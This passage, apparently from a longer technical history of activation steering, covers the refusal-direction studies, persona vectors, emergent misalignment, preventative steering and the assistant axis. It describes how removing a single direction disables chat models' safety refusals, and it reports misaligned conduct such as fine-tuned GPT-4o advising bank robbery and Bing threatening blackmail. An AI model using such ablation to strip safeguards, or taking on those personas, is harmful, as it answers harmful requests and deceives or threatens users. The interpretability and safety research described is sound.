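Panickssery's vectors hardly changed how strongly Llama 2 refused open questions, whether her team added or subtracted them. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In 2023 nobody knew how the finished model produced a refusal, and Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso, whom Panickssery was mentoring, tried to find out. They began with circuit analysis, the approach that Zou and colleagues had argued against, and ended up explaining refusal with a single direction in the model's activations.

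### Six attention heads

In *Refusal mechanisms*, a forum post from December 2023, Arditi and Obeso studied the smallest Llama 2 chat model with activation patching, which involves recording a model's activations on one input and copying some of them into its run on another. If activations from a harmful request make the model refuse a harmless one, they are sufficient for refusal. The requests differed only in the object the user wanted to make, which controlled for most other differences.

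Patching led Arditi and Obeso to six attention heads. Copying only these heads' outputs made the model hedge, and amplifying them made it refuse outright. For instance, it declined to help make a teddy bear, which it called a living being. The refusals still reflected what the user wanted to make, so Arditi and Obeso concluded that the model represents a task separately from its harmfulness. They guessed that early layers represent the task, somewhat later layers compute a "harmfulness feature" from it, and the remaining layers use both to write the reply.

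A reader asked whether the reverse worked. Arditi and Obeso had tried switching off the six heads during harmful requests and replacing their outputs with those from a harmless request, but the model still refused firmly. Arditi concluded that the heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, so there had to be other routes. Another reader wondered why a model would need six heads for one concept, and suspected that they detect different kinds of harm.

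The same post contains an early version of the later method. For each of the six heads, Arditi and Obeso computed the difference between its mean outputs on harmful and harmless requests. The six differences were similar, so they averaged them into one "refusal direction". Adding it to the residual stream made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it could suppress a refusal, which switching off the heads had failed to do. A plausible reason is that the heads write only part of the signal, whereas an edit to the residual stream also affects what other components have written there.

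### From components to a feature

By April 2024 Arditi and Obeso were working in a larger team supervised by Neel Nanda, who had found the linear representation of the board in Othello-GPT. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team reported that further patching had revealed the rough outlines of a circuit, but that they had "struggled" to learn much about refusal from it. They had therefore switched from asking which components matter to asking what property, or feature, the model represents when it is about to refuse.

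In a footnote, the team suggested why the circuit search went badly. Fine-tuning seems to change a model's weights only a little, nudging activations towards certain regions instead of building new circuits. The team thought models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, so there might have been no separate refusal circuit to find. They presented this explanation as hindsight, and it had not guided their choice of method.

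They now hypothesized that many different harmful requests all produce one shared feature, which puts the model into a refusing mode. Anthropic's interpretability team had already described features that seem to trigger an action lasting many tokens. The hypothesis would also explain the failure with the six heads. If many components detect different kinds of harm and all write to the same direction, the others still produce refusal when a few are switched off.

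It follows that preventing the model from representing the feature should reduce refusals, and adding the feature should make the model refuse harmless requests. If the feature is a direction, as the linear picture suggests, directional ablation can prevent the model from representing it, and activation addition can add it.

Arditi and colleagues confirmed both predictions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, with little effect on most tests of general ability, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

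The second prediction was safer. The team called its success unsurprising, since Zou and colleagues and Arditi and Obeso had already increased refusals by adding a direction. The first could easily have failed. Switching off the six heads had not worked, Panickssery's averaged vectors had barely affected refusals in free text, and one of her early methods for steering a model away from refusing had made its text too incoherent to be useful. If refusal depended on several unrelated signals, removing one direction should have made little difference.

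### Why the team removed the direction instead of subtracting it

The hypothesis does not imply a method for removing the feature. According to Arditi, the team first tried ordinary activation addition with a negative coefficient, but could not consistently prevent refusals while keeping the text coherent. He also gave a more specific reason for trying ablation. The activations' component along the refusal direction is about zero on most harmless requests and strongly positive on harmful ones.

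Suppose, for illustration, that harmless requests have a component of 0 and that harmful ones range from 2 to 8, with an average of 5. Subtracting 5 from both groups moves the harmful requests to between −3 and 3 and the harmless ones to −5, a value neither group normally has. Ablation moves the harmful requests to 0 and leaves the harmless ones unchanged, because they are already there. This advantage depends on the harmless requests being at 0, and if they averaged 1, ablation would change them too.

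The choice of ablation therefore came from a simple geometric argument that combined a failed experiment with a measurement. The linear representation hypothesis could not have replaced the measurement, because it implies that a concept has a direction but doesn't predict where ordinary text lies along it.

Arditi later offered a more general "rough mental model", though he was not sure it was right. Some features, such as sentiment, seem to be continuous, and steering works well both ways. Others, such as refusal, seem to be binary, either on or off. Adding the direction turns such a feature on, but the way to turn it off is to remove the direction, since a strongly negative amount of refusal may be meaningless. This could become a predictive theory if researchers could tell in advance which features are binary.

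The mathematical operation was already old. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used it on word vectors in 2016, and Zou and colleagues had removed directions from language models to imitate lesion studies. Arditi also pointed readers to the 2023 work on optimal concept erasure, which had removed gender and parts of speech from a model's activations. Arditi's team discovered that removing a single direction could largely switch off a complex behaviour learned in fine-tuning, and that this worked across many models.

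### A dispute over priority

Andy Zou and a co-author objected that *Representation Engineering* had already shown this. Their paper used a harmfulness direction to make a model refuse more often, and a public demonstration reversed the direction's sign to make a model refuse less. They regarded ablation as one version of a more general edit, and said they had tried ablation and found little benefit. They sharply criticised the April post for not citing their work.

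Arditi apologised for the omission, and his team added a section on earlier research. But he rejected the claim that the results were the same. The earlier paper had reported only an increase in refusals, and only in one model. His team had not known about the demonstration, which covered a single prompt. Zou's co-author wrote that a fair citation would resolve the matter.

Zou's team has the better claim to the idea of controlling refusal with a direction, and Arditi's team to the finding that removing such a direction works consistently across models. Both teams accepted the linear picture, which was compatible with subtraction working as well as removal or working less well. One team expected the two methods to do about equally well, but the other had found that they did not.

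### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi's team called the direction the "refusal direction" for convenience, but wrote that it might represent harm, danger or something people could not interpret. Their comparison of harmful and harmless requests could not settle the question, because the model usually refused the harmful ones and answered the harmless ones. The difference in means therefore mixed harmfulness with refusal, much as White's smile vector had mixed smiling with gender.

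There was already some evidence that a model's representation of harmfulness is separate from its refusal. In his reply to Zou, Arditi pointed out that the harmfulness directions in *Representation Engineering* still classified requests with 90% accuracy after jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) had caused the model to comply. Those directions therefore tracked whether a request was harmful, and something else must have determined whether the model refused.

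Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They examined three chat models at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last of the fixed tokens that follow it. At the first point, the activations for these requests mostly resembled those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the second, they resembled those for requests that had received the same response. The difference in mean activations gave a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees.

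Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals did not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. With the harmfulness direction added, the models began to answer "Certainly" about harmless requests, but with the refusal direction added, they generally kept answering "No".

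If the refusal direction represented harm, it should have pushed the answers the other way. It seems instead to carry a tendency to decline, and perhaps partly a preference for negative words, which fits the researchers' description of it as a surface-level signal. In their account, a model first represents a request as harmful and then forms a separate signal to refuse, and Arditi's team had mostly been removing the second. Arditi and Obeso had guessed a similar sequence in 2023, but they treated harmfulness as the feature that triggers refusal and did not look for a second feature.

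### Several directions for one behaviour

Arditi's team had found one direction per model that worked, but this did not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more by optimisation instead of averaging. They required that adding more of a direction steadily increase refusals, and that removing it reduce refusals without changing the model's replies to harmless requests.

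They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. If b₁ to b_N are directions at right angles to each other, the cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in a cone had only weak effects, especially in smaller models.

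Directions at right angles might still belong to a single mechanism. If v has length one and r is at right angles to it, removing v from an activation h leaves its component along r unchanged:

r·(h − (h·v)v) = r·h

Editing one direction leaves perpendicular directions unchanged at the point of the edit, but later layers are nonlinear and can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers.

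They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met it and still affected refusal, although later ones tended to have weaker effects. In one model, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests they were not all versions of the same signal.

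An optimiser that can adjust more than a thousand numbers may find directions that influence a model's output but that the model rarely uses. Wollschläger and colleagues checked one of their directions and found that changes to the input text could suppress it, so normal inputs can in principle affect it. However, they also used optimisation to produce that text. They trained all their directions towards the same example replies, which may have made separate mechanisms harder to find.

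Their results suggest that the original difference-in-means direction contains more than refusal. Removing it lowered one Gemma 2 model's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the direction they had optimised to avoid side effects lowered it only to 56.7.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, for example because a question is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. In the model whose directions they compared most closely, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions for safety refusals tended to be more similar to each other than to directions for refusals based on missing information or abilities.

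Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the main difference was in the wording. The direction from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not human, and the direction from incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. However, the similarity in refusal rates is partly a ceiling effect. At the strengths Joad and colleagues used for their main results, the models refused almost everything in most cases, so any two effective directions would look alike. Some directions unrelated to safety reached this point more gradually.

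Removing directions showed clearer differences. Removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal often had little effect on the others, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds affected them broadly. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of these learned directions appeared in all the kinds of refusal, and many others appeared in only one or a few. The researchers conclude that refusals share a common core, with additions for particular topics and styles.

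A simplified calculation shows how a common core could produce these results. Suppose each of the 11 directions has length 1 and is the sum of the common core and a part unique to that direction, with the core and the unique parts all at right angles to each other. If the cosine between any two directions is 0.5, the core's squared length must be 0.5, so its length is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Adding any of the directions therefore shifts the model's activations equally far along the core.

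Now average the 11 directions. The common part stays at 0.71, but the separate parts together shrink to

0.71 / √11 ≈ 0.21

so the average is about 17 degrees from the common part, compared with 45 degrees for each single direction. If an activation points along one kind's direction, removing another kind's direction takes away only half of the common part, but removing the average takes away all of it. The separate parts behave like the noise in a set of contrast pairs, and averaging over different kinds of refusal reduces them in the same way.

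Two later studies found further complications. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits one Gemma model's refusal direction into a part that produces warnings about dangerous content and a part that produces more evasive replies. Its experiments favour two distinct circuits over two detectors that feed into a single circuit. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that in a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, refusal also depends on that reasoning.

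### The return of the circuit

The April post left open how a model computes the refusal direction from harmful text and how that direction then leads to a refusal. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) returned to circuit analysis to answer the second question in *What Drives Representation Steering?* They compared runs of a model on the same text with and without a refusal vector, so the runs differed only in the edit and its effects. Arditi and Obeso had compared runs on different requests, which differed in content as well as harmfulness.

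In three models, about 10% of the connections after the edit were enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect. In one of these models, random sets of connections twice that size recovered less than 10% of the effect. Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors from three methods in two of the models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and the circuit for one vector worked well for the others. Quite different directions may therefore have similar steering effects because later layers process them through the same connections, which adds another possible explanation for the similarity.

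The vectors mostly changed what information the attention heads passed on, and had little effect on which earlier tokens the heads attended to. When Cheng and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed, steering lost only about 9% of its effect. These results describe how an added vector spreads through a model, which may differ from how the model refuses without one. They do not show how the model computes the direction from the text. But finding the direction first had made it easier to find a circuit, the reverse of the order Arditi and Obeso had expected.

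### How much theory contributed

Theory played a larger part in directional ablation than in the earlier steering methods. The idea that models represent features as linear directions gave the team a reason to look for one shared feature and a way to remove it. But the team turned to features because its circuit work had stalled. It had already computed a refusal direction during that work, and it tried ablation after subtracting the direction gave disappointing results.

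The hypothesis also implied both main results, but it is less clear whether the team used it to predict the first one. The April post presents the hypothesis and the results together, and no earlier written prediction is known. The post credits Arditi with having "initially discovered" the effect of removing the direction. He may have tested the idea because he expected it to work, or the team may have stated the hypothesis after seeing that it did.

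For the April post, the team selected each model's direction only by how well removing it reduced refusals. They then added the same direction to activations for harmless requests, and the models refused. If removing the direction had merely disrupted what a model learned in fine-tuning, there would have been no particular reason for adding it to cause refusals. The second experiment therefore tested the claim that the direction carries a signal to refuse, which makes the result more convincing than an explanation fitted afterwards.

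Because of the geometry, Arditi's team could also avoid some of the searching that earlier teams had done. Removing the direction involves no coefficient to tune. When the team added the direction, it set the strength from the average component measured on harmful requests, whereas Li's team had found its strength by trial. Arditi and colleagues still had to search for the direction itself, and they concede that their way of finding it relies on heuristics. They describe the work as closer to an existence proof than to a finished method. They removed the direction throughout the model for simplicity, although Arditi reported that removal mattered only in a limited range of layers.

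The hypothesis that every refusal passes through a single feature was specific enough for later research to show where it was wrong. If it were true, and a difference in means captured that feature cleanly, directions computed from different kinds of refusal would nearly coincide, but they are often more than 50 degrees apart. The weaker claim that refusals share a large common component fits the evidence better, and it still explains why editing one direction can have a broad effect.

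## 2025 to 2026: persona vectors and the assistant axis

In July 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues published an automated way to compute a steering vector for a character trait from a written description of the trait. They called the result a persona vector. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted the work, wrote in its summary, *Persona vectors* (2025), that chatbots' characters can change without warning. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. The team's experiments on training had a more specific motive, which was other researchers' recent discovery that teaching a model one bad habit can make it behave badly in general.

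### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was surprising because the training examples contained no such answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law or car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered with each. The direction they labelled "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Adding it made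 the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

Chen's team started from a named trait and looked for its direction, whereas Wang and colleagues had first searched for what had changed and then worked out what it meant.

### From a description to a vector

The method works as follows:

1. Write a short description of the trait. For "evil", it might mention harming and manipulating people.
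2. Have a language model turn the description into instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions that could bring it out. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. Have the model under study answer the questions under both kinds of instruction.
4. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and discard answers that did not follow the instruction.
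5. At each layer, average the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, and compute the difference in means between answers with and without the trait.
6. Steer with the vectors from different layers and keep the layer that works best.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction, as in the original recipe, which gives 100 combinations on each side of the contrast.

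The last two steps come from methods such as contrastive activation addition, but the automation is new. Panickssery's team had relied on hundreds of multiple-choice questions for each behaviour, whereas Chen's team needed only a description. Automation did not make the choice of layer more predictable. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) reused the layers chosen in earlier work for *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these were layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used layer 16 for both.

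The method also requires the model to show the trait when instructed. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits on two models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused whenever the instructions contained the word "evil", so there were no responses showing the trait to average. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the same model did work, so the direction existed but the method had failed to find it.

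Zeng and colleagues also found that 24 of the traits in Qwen3-8B, including all nine that concern carrying out tasks, were already strong and hardly increased with steering, which is partly a ceiling effect.

### Predicting changes in character

Chen's team tested its vectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the models instructions that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The models' activations extended further along the evil vector before evil answers than before other answers. This was a fairly easy test, because the instructions were written to produce large differences.

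The team then fine-tuned the models on data designed to cause bad traits. Some of the data contained only mistakes, such as wrong answers to maths problems, yet models trained on those answers became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. Changes in behaviour correlated strongly with shifts along the matching persona vectors.

The vectors could also predict these changes before training. For each training question, the team compared the activations on the answer in the dataset with those on the model's own answer. If u is the persona vector rescaled to length one, the projection difference is

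average of [a(dataset answer) − a(model's own answer)]·u

Suppose the answers in a dataset average 4 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 1. The difference of 3 estimates how far training on the dataset will push the model towards sycophancy. The model's own answers are a sensible baseline because training changes little where the model would already have given the same answer.

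The team applied this to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots. Training on the conversations with the highest projection differences produced more of the trait than training on random ones, and training on those with the lowest typically produced less. The pattern held even after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples looked harmless. Requests for romantic roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

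These are real forecasts, because the team computed a number before training and checked it afterwards. But they rest more on an observed regularity than on a theory. The vectors come from a model that is following instructions, and nothing guaranteed that fine-tuning would move activations along the same directions. The team said it was unclear why it did, but suspected that a persona is a hidden factor that persists over many tokens.

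### Preventative steering

The team first tried to reduce a bad trait after training by subtracting the trait's vector whenever the model generated text. This weakened the trait but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The team then tried the counterintuitive approach of adding the trait's vector during training and removing it afterwards. The models acquired less of the trait and kept nearly all of their general knowledge.

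Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine. The explanation is that the added vector already supplies the change in character needed to fit the data, so training does not have to build it into the weights. For example, if a model's activations have a component of 1 along the evil direction and fitting the training data requires 5, the added vector can supply the other 4, and training does not need to change the weights to make up the difference.

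| Added during training | Change learned in the weights | Component after the vector is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 | −1 |

In this picture, the final component is always 5 minus the amount added, regardless of its starting value. Adding enough of the vector should therefore also remove the evil trait from a model that already has it.

Other researchers had already edited activations during training. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removed chosen directions from the activations. Chen's team suspected that this sometimes amounts to accidental preventative steering. If a model's component along the evil direction is normally negative, setting it to zero moves the model towards evil, as preventative steering does. The method's developers later separated the effect of editing the activations from the effect of blocking the training signal. Editing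 the activations accounted for most of the benefit in one model, and blocking the training signal did in another.

The team published the argument and the result together, and no earlier written forecast is known, so it is hard to say whether they predicted the effect. But the argument, or a rough version of it, probably came first, because few people would add an evil vector during training without some reason to expect a benefit.

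It is clearer that theory came first in the team's next experiment. In *follow up experiments on preventative steering* (September 2025), Chen and Arditi reasoned that a model cannot tell a true fact it has never seen from a made-up one, so teaching it new facts might also teach it to state things it is unsure of. They say this "theoretical prediction" led them to run the test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 events from after its original training data ended, and hallucination did increase. They then compared the two remedies at strengths that brought hallucination back to its original level.

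| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| After ordinary training | 93% |
| Vector subtracted after training | 37% |
| Vector added during training | 79% |

The prediction came from an argument about what training rewards, and it gave only the direction of the change. Chen and Arditi still found the right steering strengths by testing a range of values.

### Is the vaccine explanation right?

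*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested how preventative steering works, mainly by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on manipulative and cruel answers. Ordinary training raised the model's evil score to about 92 out of 100. When the evil vector was added at layer 20 during training, at a strength of 2, the score was 33. A random vector of the same length and a sycophancy vector both hardly helped, so the model was not simply learning to be evil only when some unusual signal was present.

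The team also measured the direction in which training pushed the activations, and found that it was towards evil without the vector and away from evil with it. In models that were already evil, the vector removed about as much of the trait at each strength as it prevented in a fresh model, which is what the calculation above implies.

However, the calculation implies that protection should be complete at the strength where the model predicts the training text best, because the vector then supplies exactly the shift needed to fit the data. In the experiment, that strength was about 0.75, yet even at 1 the evil score reached 63. At 9, the vector made predictions worse, but the score was only 2.8.

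In a further experiment, Grant and colleagues trained the model without any added vector but deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the evil direction. The model became almost exactly as evil as before, so it could learn the trait by other routes. Forcing that part of the signal to point away from evil cut its evil score from 90 to 0.5 over one round of training. The researchers conclude that reversing the signal is one cause of the protection but does not fully explain it.

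The vaccine argument may describe a related method, inoculation prompting, better. This method adds an instruction asking for the bad trait to the training examples and leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. In a second 2025 paper with the same main title, Nevan Wichers and colleagues report that instructions protect better when they bring out the trait more strongly. In Grant's experiments, such instructions made the training text easier to predict, whereas the evil vector at its usual strength made it harder.

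Grant's measurements also led to a correct prediction. Before any fine-tuning, the evil vector reversed the push towards both evil and sycophancy, while the sycophancy vector reversed only the push towards sycophancy. This implied that the evil vector would protect against both traits and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy. At a strength of 5, the evil vector cut sycophancy from 94 to 59, while the sycophancy vector cut evil only from 92 to 81. The measurement does not always work, since for hallucination the push reversed strongly but the score fell only from 99 to 86.

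Tang and colleagues also found weak protection against hallucination, with scores of 77 in the Qwen model and 95 in the Llama model even at the highest strength. Both groups added the vector at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi had used all layers in their experiment on new facts. The choice of layers may explain part of the difference in results, although the training data differed too.

Tang's team was mainly looking for side effects. Adding the hallucination vector during training cut the share of harmful requests that the Qwen model fulfilled from 72% to 4%. The change in hallucination itself was far smaller. Training on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the vector may have counteracted this. In the Llama model, the sycophancy vector raised the share from 8% to 12%. MMLU scores barely changed in either case, so they did not reveal these effects.

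### Is the model playing a character?

The word "persona" suggests a theory in which a language model plays characters, and a bad trait appears when training makes the model play a different character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state this theory explicitly in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a model first learns to imitate the many people and fictional characters in its training text, and later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, which pairs a question with an answer, one asks what sort of character would answer the question that way.

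This idea explains emergent misalignment, because someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious in general. It also explains inoculation prompting, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues say the idea is not original and trace it to writings from 2022. People were still surprised when Betley's team published its result in 2025, even though the idea was already available.

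It can also be hard to predict which character an example suggests. Tan's team trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and this too caused some emergent misalignment. They attribute this to the model detecting malice in these answers. If the model had become a harmless eccentric instead, that would have fit the theory just as well.

If later training only selects a character, directions for traits should exist before that training begins. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from successive versions of the model OLMo-3 during its initial training on text. Usable vectors for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of that training, and vectors from early versions could steer the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final form, so the directions still changed a great deal.

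This supports the theory, but a model would probably also have early directions for concepts such as cruelty or flattery if it had learned them from text as general concepts, without organising them into characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) offer more specific evidence in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found directions that control emergent misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for text related to those directions. The search repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination.

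*Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats persona vectors as "gateway features" and cites evidence that training reduces errors faster by adjusting a general trait than by teaching the model a narrow habit. This would explain why bad behaviour spreads, whether or not the trait belongs to a character.

The method for extracting persona vectors does not depend on what a persona is. Moskvoretskii's team notes that researchers have no precise definition of the word and use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". Grant's team computed a persona vector for writing in capital letters, which is a matter of style rather than personality. The idea of a character is therefore mostly a way to describe extraction. It mattered more in the experiments on training, where it gave researchers a reason to expect that narrow data would shift a broad trait.

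### The assistant axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, it should have a place among them in activation space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate that place, which they suspected was a direction or region. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and computed an average activation for each role, much as Chen's team had done for traits. They then looked for the directions along which the roles varied most.

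The main direction was similar in all three models, running from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants. The activations of the ordinary Assistant, with no assigned role, lay almost at the professional end of this direction but somewhere in the middle along the other main directions. The team had found the direction using only the roles, so the Assistant's extreme position was not a product of the method.

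After seeing this, the team defined the assistant axis as another difference in means, the average ordinary activation minus the average over all fully played roles. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to adopt other identities. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally said that it was a language model, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, which the hypothesis had not predicted.

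The team also tracked models' positions on the axis during conversations. Models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away when simulated users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own awareness. The researchers call this persona drift, but the model seems to respond mostly to what the user has just written, because the user's latest message predicted the model's position quite well but its change from the previous turn poorly. Long conversations may therefore cause trouble largely because the messages change.

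Position on the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), accounting for about 15 to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

To keep models near the Assistant end, Lu's team introduced activation capping. If v is the axis rescaled to length one and τ is a minimum value, then

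h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v

With τ = 3, an activation with a component of 5 is unchanged and one with a component of 1 moves up to 3, whereas addition would have moved both. The rule follows from the aim of correcting only unusual activations, much as Arditi's choice of ablation followed from where harmless requests lay along the refusal direction.

The team searched for the best settings by trying four values of τ and many ranges of layers, and settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Capping then cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a role, without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. But the team chose these settings because they did well on these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. In a few long conversations outside the tests, capping also stopped the models from encouraging delusions and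 suicidal thoughts.

Later work has extended persona vectors in two directions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) traces control over a persona to particular attention heads, so circuits are again part of the explanation, as they were for refusal. *VSPO* (2026) steers a model during reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, so that the model learns from the varied behaviour steering produces.

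### What theory contributed

Theory led to preventative steering more directly than to most earlier methods. But the argument was about how training changes a model, and it required only a vector that already worked. The persona vectors themselves came from automating a familiar method. For the assistant axis, Lu's team used the idea of a default character to decide where to look, then chose the direction based on the pattern they found.

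This work also produced more predictions than earlier steering research. Projection differences predicted the effects of training data, Chen and Arditi predicted that new facts would increase hallucination, and Grant's team predicted which vector would protect against which trait. The most precise of these predictions came from measurements on the model being studied. The idea that models play characters could at best help predict whether a trait would increase or decrease.

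None of these theories determined which layers to steer or how strongly, so researchers continued to run sweeps or copy settings from earlier ones. Tang's team had no earlier sweep to copy for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it used the layers at the same relative depth as in the smaller model, acknowledging that they might not be the best.

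## 2023 to 2026: explanations of why adding a vector works

Formal explanations of steering began to appear in late 2023, after Turner's, Li's and Zou's teams had published their methods. These explanations start from different assumptions, and most cover only part of what happens in a steered model.

### An exact result at the last layer

In November 2023, six months after the first GPT-2 results, Park, Choe and Veitch replaced the informal hypothesis with definitions in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They noticed that researchers used "linear" for three different findings, and proved how these are related: pairs of words such as king and queen differ in a common direction, a linear probe can read a concept, and adding a vector can change it. Veitch had already worked on a similar account for image generators with Wang, Gui and colleagues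 in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*.

The result for steering follows from how a language model chooses a word. The model ends with one vector λ for the text so far, and it has a fixed output vector γ(y) for every token y. The probability of y is proportional to

exp(λ·γ(y))

The log-odds between two tokens are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so

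log [ P(queen) / P(king) ] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Replacing λ with λ + αv raises these log-odds by

α × v·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

For example, if the dot product is 0.5 and α is 4, the log-odds rise by 2, which multiplies the odds of "queen" relative to "king" by about 7.4 for any prompt.

This calculation is exact for any vector v without a hypothesis about concepts, but the hypothesis is needed to explain why one vector can affect many pairs of words. If "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man", a single v can make the female word more likely relative to the male word in both pairs. If v is also at right angles to "King" minus "king", it doesn't affect capitalisation.

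Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the smallest Llama 2 model. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up clearly better than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Adding a male-to-female vector to the model's final vector for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", while the log-odds between "King" and "king" stayed about the same.

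However, they computed this vector from the output vectors of word pairs rather than from activations on contrasting prompts, because prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find. The experiment therefore supports their definitions more directly than it supports the usual steering method.

Other researchers have criticised these definitions. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a pair of words can differ in several concepts at once. Lee and colleagues add that some features have no natural pair, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature found in one of Anthropic's models.

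Ordinary right angles also have no special meaning, because stretching the space of the vectors λ and compensating in the output vectors leaves every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore defined a different measure of angle, under which concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. They found that most were, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* attributes confusion about the hypothesis to this freedom to stretch the space, since versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they count as the same.

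### Why the result does not extend to middle layers

Nearly everyone who steers language models edits a middle layer. Let F stand for all the computation after the edit. The change in the model's output scores is then

F(h + αv) − F(h)

h cancels at the last layer, where F only takes dot products, but not in a middle layer, where F is nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, s − 3), where s is the strength of a concept, and the steering vector adds 1 to s. The neuron's output stays at 0 if s was 1, but rises from 1 to 2 if s was 4.

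The model rescales its last-layer activation just before it computes the probabilities, and the exact result holds for a vector added after this rescaling. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers.

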